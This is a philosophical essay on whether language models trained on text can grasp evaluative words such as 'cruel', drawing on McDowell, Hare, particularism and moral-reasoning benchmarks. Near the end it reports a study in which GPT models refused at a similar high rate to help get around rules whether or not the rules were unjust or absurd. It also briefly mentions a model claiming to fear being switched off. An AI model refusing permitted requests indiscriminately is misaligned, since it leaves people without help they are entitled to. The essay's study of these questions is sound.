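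How much of this a learner can use is a separate question. While Michael Ventris was deciphering Linear B, a Bronze Age script from Greece and Crete, he worked largely with descriptive tables of which signs occurred where. After he succeeded in 1952, scholars could read the tablets as records of sheep, oil and rations, which they had been all along. Ventris had help from outside the script, since he knew Greek and guessed that some words were names of Cretan towns. A model at the start of training has no language to compare with the text it is trained on.

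The corpus seems best described as evaluative both in what it says and in what its writers were doing when they wrote it. The facts about its form are traces of that evaluation. "Evidence" can refer to either the evaluation or the traces. A beginner, whether a child or a model, has to start from the traces. The token-level objection is right about the start of training, but showing that the model can never get beyond the traces would take a further argument.

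### "Cruel" as a role among other concepts

Conceptual role theory implies that no such argument could rest on the data alone. It holds that a concept gets its meaning from its relations to other concepts. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, give the example of postage stamps, which could be made of glass, too small to see or entirely electronic. Roughly, people would still call something a stamp if they paid for it and attached it to a letter to have the letter delivered. On this view, whether a system has a concept depends on how its internal states relate to one another. Piantadosi and Hill conclude that nobody can settle this from the system's training data, architecture or objective. They would therefore reject the inference from "the model gets only token order" to "the model learns nothing evaluative", just as they would reject an inference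 from rich data to rich concepts.

They think that text can reveal conceptual roles because those roles helped to produce it, much as one can work out a theory of gravity from the movements that gravity causes in the moon. Text, they say, is a low-dimensional projection of how people use their concepts. They cite a mathematical result that one can sometimes reconstruct the geometry of a system with many dimensions from a record of just one. The result shows that intuition is a poor guide to what a learner can recover from data that looks thin. But because such reconstruction is only sometimes possible, the result doesn't show that a learner can recover cruelty from text.

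This theory seems to fit evaluative words well. "Justice" and "wit" are among Piantadosi and Hill's examples of words that have meaning but no clear referent, and both are evaluative. An octopus that can't pick out a coconut is plainly missing something, but it is less clear what picking out justice would involve. "Cruel", by contrast, does apply to particular acts, but text also connects it closely with pain, intention, excuse and shame. Piantadosi and Hill mention valence as one aspect of a word's role, relevant to some concepts and not to others. Unlike the noncognitivists' two-part analysis, the theory doesn't imply that one could remove the valence of "cruel" and leave the rest of its role intact.

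Another difficulty affects "cruel" more than "postage stamp". According to Millière and Buckner, Ned Block's original version of the theory required concepts to mediate between sensory inputs and behavioural outputs, and language models have neither in any straightforward sense. People who see cruelty may feel sick, look away or step in. If someone classified every case correctly but never had any inclination to prevent one, many philosophers would doubt that he fully understood the word. A corpus contains these reactions only to the extent that people describe or express them in writing.

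Millière and Buckner add a worry about norms. If a speaker calls a man cruel and then says that he did nothing bad, other people can point out the contradiction. A correlation between "cruel" and "bad" only makes her second sentence less probable. It is unclear whether a model that has learned the correlation has also learned that one statement counts against the other, or merely produces text as if it had.

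Other research tries to restore the link with the world that Bender and Koller found missing. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) reports that one can map word embeddings from language models onto embeddings from visual models accurately enough to retrieve visual concepts from text alone. Piantadosi and Hill cite work in which a text-trained model needed only a few examples to align its representations with the real things they stood for. These results are impressive for words like "coconut" and "red", but they help less with "cruel", since a photograph of a guard laughing beside a boy doesn't show whether the guard is laughing at him.

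Some philosophers instead argue that models inherit reference from the people who wrote the text. In Saul Kripke's theory, which Millière and Buckner summarise, a name refers to a thing because a chain of use leads back to its original naming, even if later speakers know almost nothing about it. A model might join such a chain. The theory works best for proper names and words for natural kinds, such as "water". Some moral realists believe that moral words work similarly, but if cruel acts have no non-evaluative nature in common, it is hard to say what the chain for "cruel" leads back to.

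A more modest view in the same survey is that a model's output has derivative meaning because it comes from text that people wrote. On this view, the sentence "That was cruel" on a chatbot's screen means that the act was cruel, but it doesn't follow that anybody has condemned the act. The same sentence has its usual meaning in a phrasebook, where nobody is using it to condemn anything. A model's sentences could therefore inherit evaluative content without being evaluative acts.

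### Text as part of a practice

In *Against AI Understanding and Sentience*, Durt, Froese and Fuchs question the sharp division between form and meaning that both the token-level objection and Bender and Koller's argument rely on. They ask how models that learn only form could recombine it into text with new and relevant meaning. They answer that meaning results from how a community uses language, and that some patterns of this use survive in a corpus. They compare language to a glove shaped by many hands, which moves without a hand inside it when a model produces text.

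On this account, people shaped the patterns around "cruel" by condemning things, so readers don't add the condemnation to neutral material. But Durt and colleagues also insist that a corpus records only part of how people use language, since it leaves out the situations they speak in and everything they do besides writing.

Text probably leaves out more of some kinds of evaluation than others. The web page *language games* quotes a remark from Wittgenstein's 1938 lectures that people hardly use words like "beautiful" when they make real aesthetic judgements. They use a word "something like a gesture, accompanying a complicated activity". A dressmaker who pins up a hem, steps back and says "There" has made an aesthetic judgement, and a transcript would preserve almost none of it. Moral blame may survive better, because people often discuss an absent person's behaviour at length. But people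 can also condemn a guest by staying silent at dinner, and a corpus contains that judgement only if someone describes the dinner.

Wittgenstein also says in these lectures that one has to describe ways of living to get clear about aesthetic words. For musical taste, this includes saying whether children give concerts. Novels, diaries and histories describe ways of living in great detail, so this requirement is less of an obstacle for a text-trained model than it may seem.

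Durt and colleagues expect models to favour clichés, because training rewards them for following common patterns. A Google engineer took a model's claim to have a deep fear of being switched off as a sign of sentience, although frightened computers are an old theme in films. GPT-3 also wrote a believable first-person account of anxiety during the pandemic. Durt and colleagues infer that convincing talk of feelings doesn't require feelings. Applied to value judgments, this means a model could learn the standard ways to condemn cruelty without disapproving of it, and might use them where a case called for a less standard response. Durt and colleagues admit that people do this too. Their examples come from old models, but their argument doesn't depend on bad output, since they expected the visible failures to become hard to detect.

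*LLMs grasp morality in concept* starts from a similar idea about society but reaches the opposite view of models. It treats values such as fairness as social objects, which a community creates and revises over its history. For example, a child learns the local norms, connects effort with reward, and associates these ideas with the word "fairness". Her misunderstandings then affect how others use the word. The paper argues that because people work out such values largely in language, a model loses little by having no body, and that a body would even tie it to one person's point of view. If so, evaluative words should be among the easiest for a text-trained model to learn.

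The paper concedes that its account may leave out cultures with strong oral traditions. Its definition of meaning is also easy to satisfy. Something has meaning if one experience picks out another, and the paper counts tokens as a model's experiences. Bender and Koller could reply that this definition assumes what they deny. The account is more convincing about the history of fairness than about a particular child who shouts "That's unfair!" She has learned a norm, but she is probably also reacting to getting a smaller piece of cake than someone else.

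### Predicting the word and getting the verdict right

Even if a model's internal states carry information about cruelty, they might not represent it. Millière and Buckner explain that many philosophers think a state represents something only if it can also misrepresent it. For example, a frog's brain state may occur when a fly passes and sometimes when a bee does. Calling the second case an error requires a reason to say that the state is for detecting flies. Philosophers who hold this view usually look for that reason in the process that selected the state, such as evolution or training.

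A schoolmaster's diary from 1850 might say, "It was cruel of the boy to complain of his beating." Next-token training rewards a model for giving "cruel" a high probability here because the schoolmaster wrote that word, even though most readers today would reject his verdict. A state that led the model to expect "cruel" is therefore successful by the standard of this training. That state looks more like a representation of how the schoolmaster uses the word than a representation of cruelty.

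Millière and Buckner describe a similar doubt about whether next-token prediction can give a model's states the function of representing the world outside language. They also report an argument that later stages of training can provide this function. For evaluative words, an obvious candidate is the stage in which judges rank the model's answers, since a judge may reject an answer for being cruel, however probable it was. But judges make mistakes, and training on their rankings rewards whatever they prefer.

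A child has fallible teachers too, and may one day decide that her parents were wrong about something they called cruel. Corpora contain many such decisions. For example, another writer may have quoted the diary and replied that the schoolmaster was the cruel one. To predict both writers well, a model has to learn what each would call cruel and which facts each would appeal to. But next-token training alone never requires it to decide which writer was right.

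## Do the sensibility arguments apply to models trained on such text?

McDowell's outsider only had to predict which actions the villagers would call by their word for a virtue, without deciding who was right. Next-token training rewards something very similar, so how closely a text-trained model resembles the outsider depends on which of the three restrictions the model is under.

An ordinary corpus does not restrict a model to non-evaluative input, since it is full of praise and blame even after filtering. It is non-evaluative only in form, and the speech a child hears is non-evaluative in the same sense.

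The vocabulary restriction is harder to apply, because nobody tells a model which categories to sort cases by. Suppose some state inside a model becomes active when it reads about the starved dog, the mocked boy and the girl whom nobody invited, but not when it reads about the dentist. One researcher might say that the state represents cruelty, which is an evaluative category, and another that it represents what English speakers call "cruel", which is not. Both categories fit these stories equally well. The valence dimension in embeddings doesn't settle which researcher is right, because it too could represent what is good or only what people call good. If the second researcher is right, we still need to know how the model predicts what people will call cruel, and the stance restriction bears on that question.

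The outsider does not even attempt to make sense of the villagers' admiration. If an attempt must be intentional, neither a model in training nor a barometer makes one. McDowell's reason for excluding such attempts suggests a better reading. In the passage Blomberg quotes, McDowell attacks a view which implies that the feature behind a word should be "graspable without benefit of understanding the special perspective" of its users. The test is therefore whether the learner's predictions depend on information about what those users care about.

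We could check this by describing to a model two villages where people do exactly the same things, but where one village admires a farmer who lends out his plough and the other despises anyone who lets his tools out of his sight. If the model predicts different words for the farmer in the two villages, it is using information about the villagers' concerns. A capable chatbot would probably do this. Its training favours it, because information about what people resent or forgive helps to predict what they write.

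| Restriction | Is a text-trained model under it? | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Input | No, if the corpus is an ordinary one | What the text contains |
| Vocabulary | Unclear | Whether its internal categories represent cruelty or only the use of "cruel" |
| Stance | Probably not | Whether relying on information about people's concerns counts as trying to understand them |

None of this requires the model to feel anything. Lazar asks in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* whether moral competence in a system that presumably has no feelings would be a counterexample to sentimentalism, the family of views that base moral judgement on feeling. It would not count against McDowell's argument, since he thought someone could predict how a community applies an evaluative term without sharing its admiration. It would be a bigger problem for Wiggins, because the people in his account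 learn what is funny by correcting their own amusement.

### If a model predicts "cruel" well

Suppose a model predicts very accurately which new acts people will call cruel. A noncognitivist could say that Hare's hard-bitten observer now exists, since the model picks out the acts people condemn, presumably without condemning anything itself.

But McDowell can accept that. Hare needed "cruel" to have a descriptive meaning that someone could learn separately from its evaluative meaning. The model's success is no evidence that the word has one, because the model has read millions of rebukes and excuses. Blackburn and Gibbard don't think noncognitivism needs such a meaning, so the model's success makes little difference to their position.

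The noncognitivist can improve the argument by ignoring how the model learned. After training, a model is a finite list of numbers with a procedure for using them. If we describe an act without evaluative words, the procedure returns a probability for "cruel". Someone could print out both the numbers and the procedure, and the printout would be a rule for getting from neutral descriptions to "cruel". That looks like the descriptive pattern whose existence McDowell doubted.

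A villager's brain is a finite mechanism too, though, and a complete physical description of it would supply the same kind of rule. If such a rule were enough to refute McDowell, the brain's would already refute him, without any computer. He claimed that there may be no way to group the acts that is "expressible at the level supervened upon" (quoted in Tsu 2012, *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*), which here is the descriptive level. Nobody could read a model's several billion numbers and see what cruel acts have in common.

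This reply is reasonable, but it requires the sensibility theorist to concede that someone with the right instructions can apply the word correctly without understanding its point. A patient clerk with the printout, for example, could predict people's verdicts without understanding them at all. The theorist can still claim that nobody could have produced those instructions without learning from people who do understand the word's point.

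### Borrowed sensitivity

For language models, that claim is very plausible. A colour-blind man might learn from his friends' remarks which ties clash with which shirts. He may become good at predicting what they will say about a new tie once he reads on the label that it is burgundy, but his predictions depend on their colour vision. In the same way, a model trained on people's condemnations relies on their sensitivity to cruelty. It has not mastered "cruel" independently of their concerns, which is the kind of mastery McDowell doubted was possible.

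A sensibility theorist could say that any successful learner borrowed its sensitivity from the text. Even if we removed all the commentary and left only the verdicts, "cruel" or "not cruel", she could say that the learner borrowed the sensitivity from the verdicts. But McDowell's outsider has the verdicts too. If relying on verdicts counts as borrowing, no experiment could count against her thesis. The thesis would also not be specific to evaluative words, since a child who learns "horse" relies on other people's verdicts about which animals are horses.

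She could also argue that anyone who predicts the villagers well must have grasped what they admire. This is tempting if, as McDowell holds in Tsu's account, people are competent with a moral concept because they share a form of life with its other users. McDowell borrows the philosopher Stanley Cavell's description of this, which includes a shared sense of humour and of what is outrageous, what is a rebuke and what is forgiveness. Tsu's example is an elderly Chinese man who puts on colourful costumes and dances for his aged parents. A foreigner might watch several such dances, notice what they have in common, and still not understand why they are acts of filial piety.

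That foreigner could predict that people will call the next dance pious. He would probably be wrong about whether they will call a daughter pious for giving up a post abroad to nurse her father. So whether he can predict the use of the word depends on which new cases we give him. If he got the daughter's case right, and the theorist concluded that he must have come to share the form of life after all, the theorist would be making her thesis true by definition.

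To keep her thesis testable, she has to say in advance what counts as borrowing. She can reasonably include reasons, excuses and expressions of feeling, and exclude bare verdicts. Her thesis then implies that a learner who receives only neutral descriptions and verdicts will do badly on new kinds of cases, however many cases of familiar kinds he has seen. A chatbot's skill with "cruel" neither confirms nor refutes this, because no chatbot has learned that way.

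### Do finitely many examples require a pattern?

Jackson, Pettit and Smith (2000), in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, give a reason to expect such a learner to succeed. They begin with how descriptive information changes our verdicts. We hear that someone broke a promise and think she acted wrongly. Then we learn that she did it to save a life, and we change our minds. When we learn that many more people died as a result, we go back to thinking she acted wrongly.

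Their opponents are moral particularists, who deny that any general principles connect the descriptive features of acts with their moral status. The three philosophers take this view to imply shapelessness. As Tsu presents it, their argument against it runs roughly as follows:

1. Everyone learns a moral word from a finite number of examples.
2. People can then apply the word correctly to new acts.
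3. The best explanation is that the acts have something descriptive in common, which people have latched onto.
4. Therefore the acts are not shapeless.

The common element may be very complicated, and it may be a list joined by "or". Suppose one cruel act involves mockery, a second mockery and hunger, a third hunger and confinement, and a fourth only confinement. No single feature occurs in all four, but each involves mockery or hunger or confinement. This list is too broad, since it also covers satire, religious fasting and quarantine. A pattern that fits all and only the cruel acts would need a great many qualifications.

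Some arithmetic shows why the third step is attractive. Suppose 30 yes-or-no features are enough to describe any act. There are then 2³⁰, or about 1.07 billion, possible combinations. If the verdict on each combination were like a separate coin toss, someone who had memorized a million verdicts would still be guessing about a combination she had not seen. If she does better than chance, the verdicts she has seen must carry information about the others.

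Jackson, Pettit and Smith also rely on what they regard as a platitude, that words apply to things because of how the things are. They argue that if wrong acts had nothing descriptive in common, we would be responding to "a mess", and it would be incredible that we apply "wrong" to them so consistently. They point out that we ask people to justify treating similar cases differently. For example, someone who opposes contraception because it is unnatural has to explain why he doesn't object to spectacles.

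Tsu has several replies. People can only learn a pattern that is short and clear enough for them, yet nobody has stated one even for "game". Experiments by the psychologist Eleanor Rosch found that people take longer to identify penguins as birds than to identify robins as birds. This suggests that they compare an animal with typical birds instead of checking for a feature that all birds share. Other research explains competence through rules of thumb with exceptions. We infer that Tweety flies when we are told it is a bird, and we withdraw the inference when we learn it is a penguin. As for the platitude, people consistently call both jadeite and nephrite jade, although the two differ in structure and chemical composition.

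Tsu asks how anyone could learn a pattern that is too complex to state. This objection is less convincing now that neural networks routinely learn such patterns, although they may do it differently from people. Typical examples and rules of thumb weaken the third step, since they let a learner succeed even if no feature is common to all and only the cruel acts. But they also help the outsider. If the villagers recognize generosity by comparing new acts with typical generous ones, and all the acts can be described neutrally, he can make the same comparisons.

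He would still fail if he had the wrong idea of which acts are similar. Tsu raises this issue too, noting that jadeite and nephrite are alike by some measures and unlike by others. For kindness, as the example of the two doctors showed, the right measure depends on what people value. Whether a learner could discover that measure from verdicts alone is an empirical question. The argument from finite learning doesn't settle it, because that argument starts from the success of people who had much more than verdicts to learn from.

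### Dancy's appeal to networks

Particularists have to explain how anyone learns moral words without principles. In *Can a Particularist Learn the Difference Between Right and Wrong?* (1999), Jonathan Dancy argues against the charge that we could acquire moral concepts from instances only if the instances were similar in a way that particularists cannot accept. According to Blomberg, Dancy appeals to theories of typical examples and to connectionist models, which are networks of simple units like those in today's language models. Dancy takes them to show that it is at least possible for a natural creature to master a shapeless concept.

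Networks show that a learner can sort cases without being given a principle, and often nobody can extract one afterwards. But a trained network still computes a definite output from each input, so its competence follows a pattern even when people can't state the rule. Marcello Guarini's *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition* uses small networks that classify moral cases to raise doubts about Dancy's suggestion. Guarini is interested in standards short enough for a person to survey, and he treats them as attempts to state the ways cases resemble one another.

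Dancy's appeal is also in tension with his view that a visitor who missed the point of a thick term could not predict its use from descriptive similarities alone. If a network learned a shapeless concept from neutral descriptions and verdicts, it would have done what he said the visitor could not. He can avoid this tension by supposing that the network receives cases already described in evaluative terms, but then the network has evidence that the visitor was assumed to lack.

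Blackburn has a different reason to expect the outsider to do fairly well. According to Blomberg, he thinks that most thick terms have a descriptive shape because words with a shape are easier to teach and learn. That ease matters less for a model trained on trillions of words. But children had to be able to learn "cruel" long before such models existed, so Blackburn's point still gives some reason to think that the word isn't hopelessly irregular.

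### What commentary adds

People rarely give children and language models verdicts alone. They also explain why an act was cruel, or what would have excused it, and this makes learning much easier. Suppose that in some village an act counts as cruel if and only if two particular features, out of the 30, are both present. There are 435 possible pairs. A verdict has only two possible values, so even a well-chosen case is only guaranteed to rule out about half the remaining pairs. A learner would need at least nine verdicts to be sure of the right pair. The comment "It was cruel because he knew she was frightened and carried on" could identify both features at once.

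Commentary also links acts that seem to have little in common. One writer says a starved dog did nothing to deserve it, and another says the same about a girl nobody invited to a party. A learner can then group the two acts by these comments. So if it later does well with new cases, we can't infer that it found a descriptive pattern among the acts themselves.

A defender of Jackson, Pettit and Smith could point out that the new cases come without comments. If the learner reads only that a boy hid his sister's crutches, and predicts that people will say she did not deserve it, it has still gone from a description to a verdict. This does suggest that there is some way to get from one to the other, as there was in the printout and the villager's brain. But the learner found it with the help of people's reasons, so its success doesn't show that McDowell's outsider could have found it without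 them.

### Can a model fill the gaps?

No corpus covers every act, so a model has to go beyond what it has read. Queloz (2025), in *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?*, doubts that models can do this as well in ethics and politics as in subjects such as geography. He calls the truths in a domain systematic if they are consistent and support one another, so that we can infer some from others. In an example he takes from the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, a three-by-three grid contains a single x. If you know that the x is not in the first or third row, and not in the right-hand square of the middle row, you can infer that it is not in the right-hand column.

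Queloz thinks that truths about values fit together much less well. He draws on value pluralism, according to which there are many distinct values, some of them conflict, and no common scale or fixed ranking settles every conflict. If two beliefs about geography contradict each other, at least one is false. But if loyalty gives me a reason to keep a secret and honesty gives me a reason to reveal it, neither reason need be mistaken. Whichever one I act against, I may still feel regret or have reason to apologize. Queloz quotes a joint essay from 1978 in which Wiggins and Williams deny that there is any "secret axiological ordering principle", or hidden principle that orders values. According to the essay, the subject matter of moral philosophy is a highly varied set of human concerns, many of which conflict with each other.

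A model can represent such conflicts. Queloz discusses Kaleido, a model that lists the values relevant to a situation, such as lying to protect a friend's feelings. It labels each value as supporting or opposing the lie and scores the value's relevance. But Kaleido's training data came from GPT-4, so the score mainly reflects how likely GPT-4 is to mention the value. In Queloz's view, representing the conflict between honesty and friendship does not help Kaleido fill in what its data left out.

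Queloz's difficulty concerns how truths about different values fit together, whereas shapelessness concerns what the instances of a single term have in common. "It was honest to tell him, but it was cruel" expresses a conflict between values, though a speaker may have no trouble applying either word. Facts about usage are consistent with one another even where people's evaluations conflict, as Sidgwick's example of gambling showed, and a model that predicts usage can rely on that consistency. Queloz's argument therefore bears more on advice about what to do, and he concludes that the person who has to act must judge for herself what matters most. It affects single words mainly where people have to weigh values to apply them, as when they ask whether hiding a diagnosis from a patient was kind or cowardly.

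*How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues, against Queloz, that current architectures are indifferent to systematic relations in every domain, and that the trouble with norms is only a symptom of this. If so, a model that failed on new cases of "cruel" might fail just as badly on words that nobody considers evaluative, and testing only "cruel" would not reveal this.

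### A fairer outsider

An experiment closer to McDowell's story would have to meet several conditions:

1. Observers describe a large number of real incidents without using evaluative words. They write at length, and they don't know which word the experiment is about.
2. Members of the community say whether their word applies to each incident. The learner sees these verdicts only as a meaningless mark, such as "K", so it can't use anything it already knows about "cruel".
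3. The learner gets no reasons, excuses or expressions of feeling.
4. The experimenters test it on incidents it has not seen, including new kinds. For example, it might learn from blows and insults, then face a forgotten invitation.
5. A second learner gets the same incidents with the community's comments.
6. Both learners also try to learn a word such as "game", which is hard to define but not evaluative.

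The first condition matters because choosing what to mention is already a large part of moral judgement. Lazar observes that anyone who has described a real situation in fewer than 500 words has done almost all the work of noticing what matters in it. An observer who knew the word was "cruel" would probably mention that the boy was frightened and leave out the colour of his coat.

The learner must also understand the descriptions without having already read praise and blame, a condition that is much harder to meet. A model that learned English from an ordinary corpus has read a great deal of both. Replacing "cruel" with "K" would not help much, because a chatbot could guess from a few examples what K stood for. Someone would have to train a model from scratch on text with no evaluation in it, and, as Hare warned, evaluative words are almost impossible to avoid. Even with the obvious words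 deleted, the model could learn what people mind from reports of tears, apologies and punishments. A small model with a simple vocabulary might be a practical compromise.

Suppose K applies to half of the test incidents, so that guessing gives 50%. These invented scores, for new kinds of incident, show how one might interpret the results:

| "Cruel", verdicts only | "Game", verdicts only | "Cruel", with comments | What the result would favour |
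|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 90% | Hare's view that an observer can extrapolate from descriptive qualities |
| 60% | 90% | 90% | The sensibility theorist's view that evaluative words pose a special problem |
| 60% | 60% | 90% | Väyrynen's suggestion that the difficulty is a general one |

None of these results would be conclusive. A learner might score 60% because it had too few examples, so the experimenters would also need to check whether its score was still rising as they added more. The result in the first row would be the most damaging to the sensibility theorist, as long as she had agreed beforehand that verdicts don't count as borrowing.

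### How models judge new cases

Nobody appears to have run an experiment like this. The nearest evidence comes from studies that test finished chatbots on moral cases that were probably not in their training data.

Some of these studies test whether a model notices what matters. In the experiment by Kilov and colleagues, several models did worse than people on new, noisy scenarios. Lazar, who took part in the project, says it had only twelve cases. His group has since generated more than 4,000 cases and kept 1,000 that passed its quality checks. These cover different kinds of moral concern and areas of life, from close relationships to public affairs. The researchers asked models to list the morally relevant features of each case, then asked again after adding irrelevant details, a surrounding chat transcript or other distractions. The two lists largely agreed.

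Lazar concludes that models disregard the distractions. But he compares a model's answers with and without distractions, so a model that made the same mistake both times would still look reliable. He also concedes that the test may be too easy, although the distractions completely disrupted a very small model's answers.

Other researchers compare models with experts. For the MoReBench benchmark, philosophers wrote criteria for a good analysis of each of 1,000 cases, and the best models satisfied about 60–70% of them, weighted by importance. MINT Lab reports that models averaged 77.5% on criteria about avoiding harm but only 41.5% on those about logical reasoning. Lazar's group suspected that the evaluation method made models look worse than they were. When the group had models write the criteria themselves, agreement with the experts' criteria rose as high as 89%. Lazar takes this to show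 that models either reason well about individual written cases already or could easily learn to.

Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), whose work MINT Lab summarizes, come closest to using a community's own verdicts, but their results are messier. They gave seven models more than 10,000 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Llama 2 blamed the writer in 79.2% of cases, while Claude Haiku cleared the writer in 86.9%. Yet the models' combined verdicts came close to the human consensus. One possible explanation is that the models pick up much the same information about who was at fault but have different thresholds for assigning blame. These models are now old, and newer ones may agree more.

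All these models were trained on ordinary text, so none was under the input restriction. The forum's writers also tell their own stories, and someone who writes "my selfish sister" has already supplied part of the moral judgment. Video partly avoids this problem because it shows many details that nobody selected for their moral importance. Lazar's group has labelled 190 first-person clips for this purpose, but has no human scores to compare with the models' scores, and people still chose the clips.

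The studies also measure something other than the use of thick terms. Lazar's group assesses whether an answer is reasonable and well argued, and deliberately treats no moral verdict as correct. A model could do very well by that standard and still misjudge which acts a particular community would call cruel.

Later training also makes the results harder to interpret. In another of the group's studies, users asked for help getting around rules, some of which were unjust or absurd. GPT models refused at nearly the same high rate whether or not the rule deserved to be followed. Lazar attributes this to their later training, not to an inability to recognize a bad rule, so a model that fails in a new case may still have the concept.

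Success also doesn't show what a model learned from text alone. The group also tested whether models make coherent choices, using sets of seven statements that differ only in how much of some good or bad thing they involve. A model that chooses saving ten people over some alternative, for example, should choose saving a hundred over that alternative at least as often. GLM 4.5 Base, which had not gone through the later stages of training, scored 10%, while the best finished models scored between 70% and 80%.
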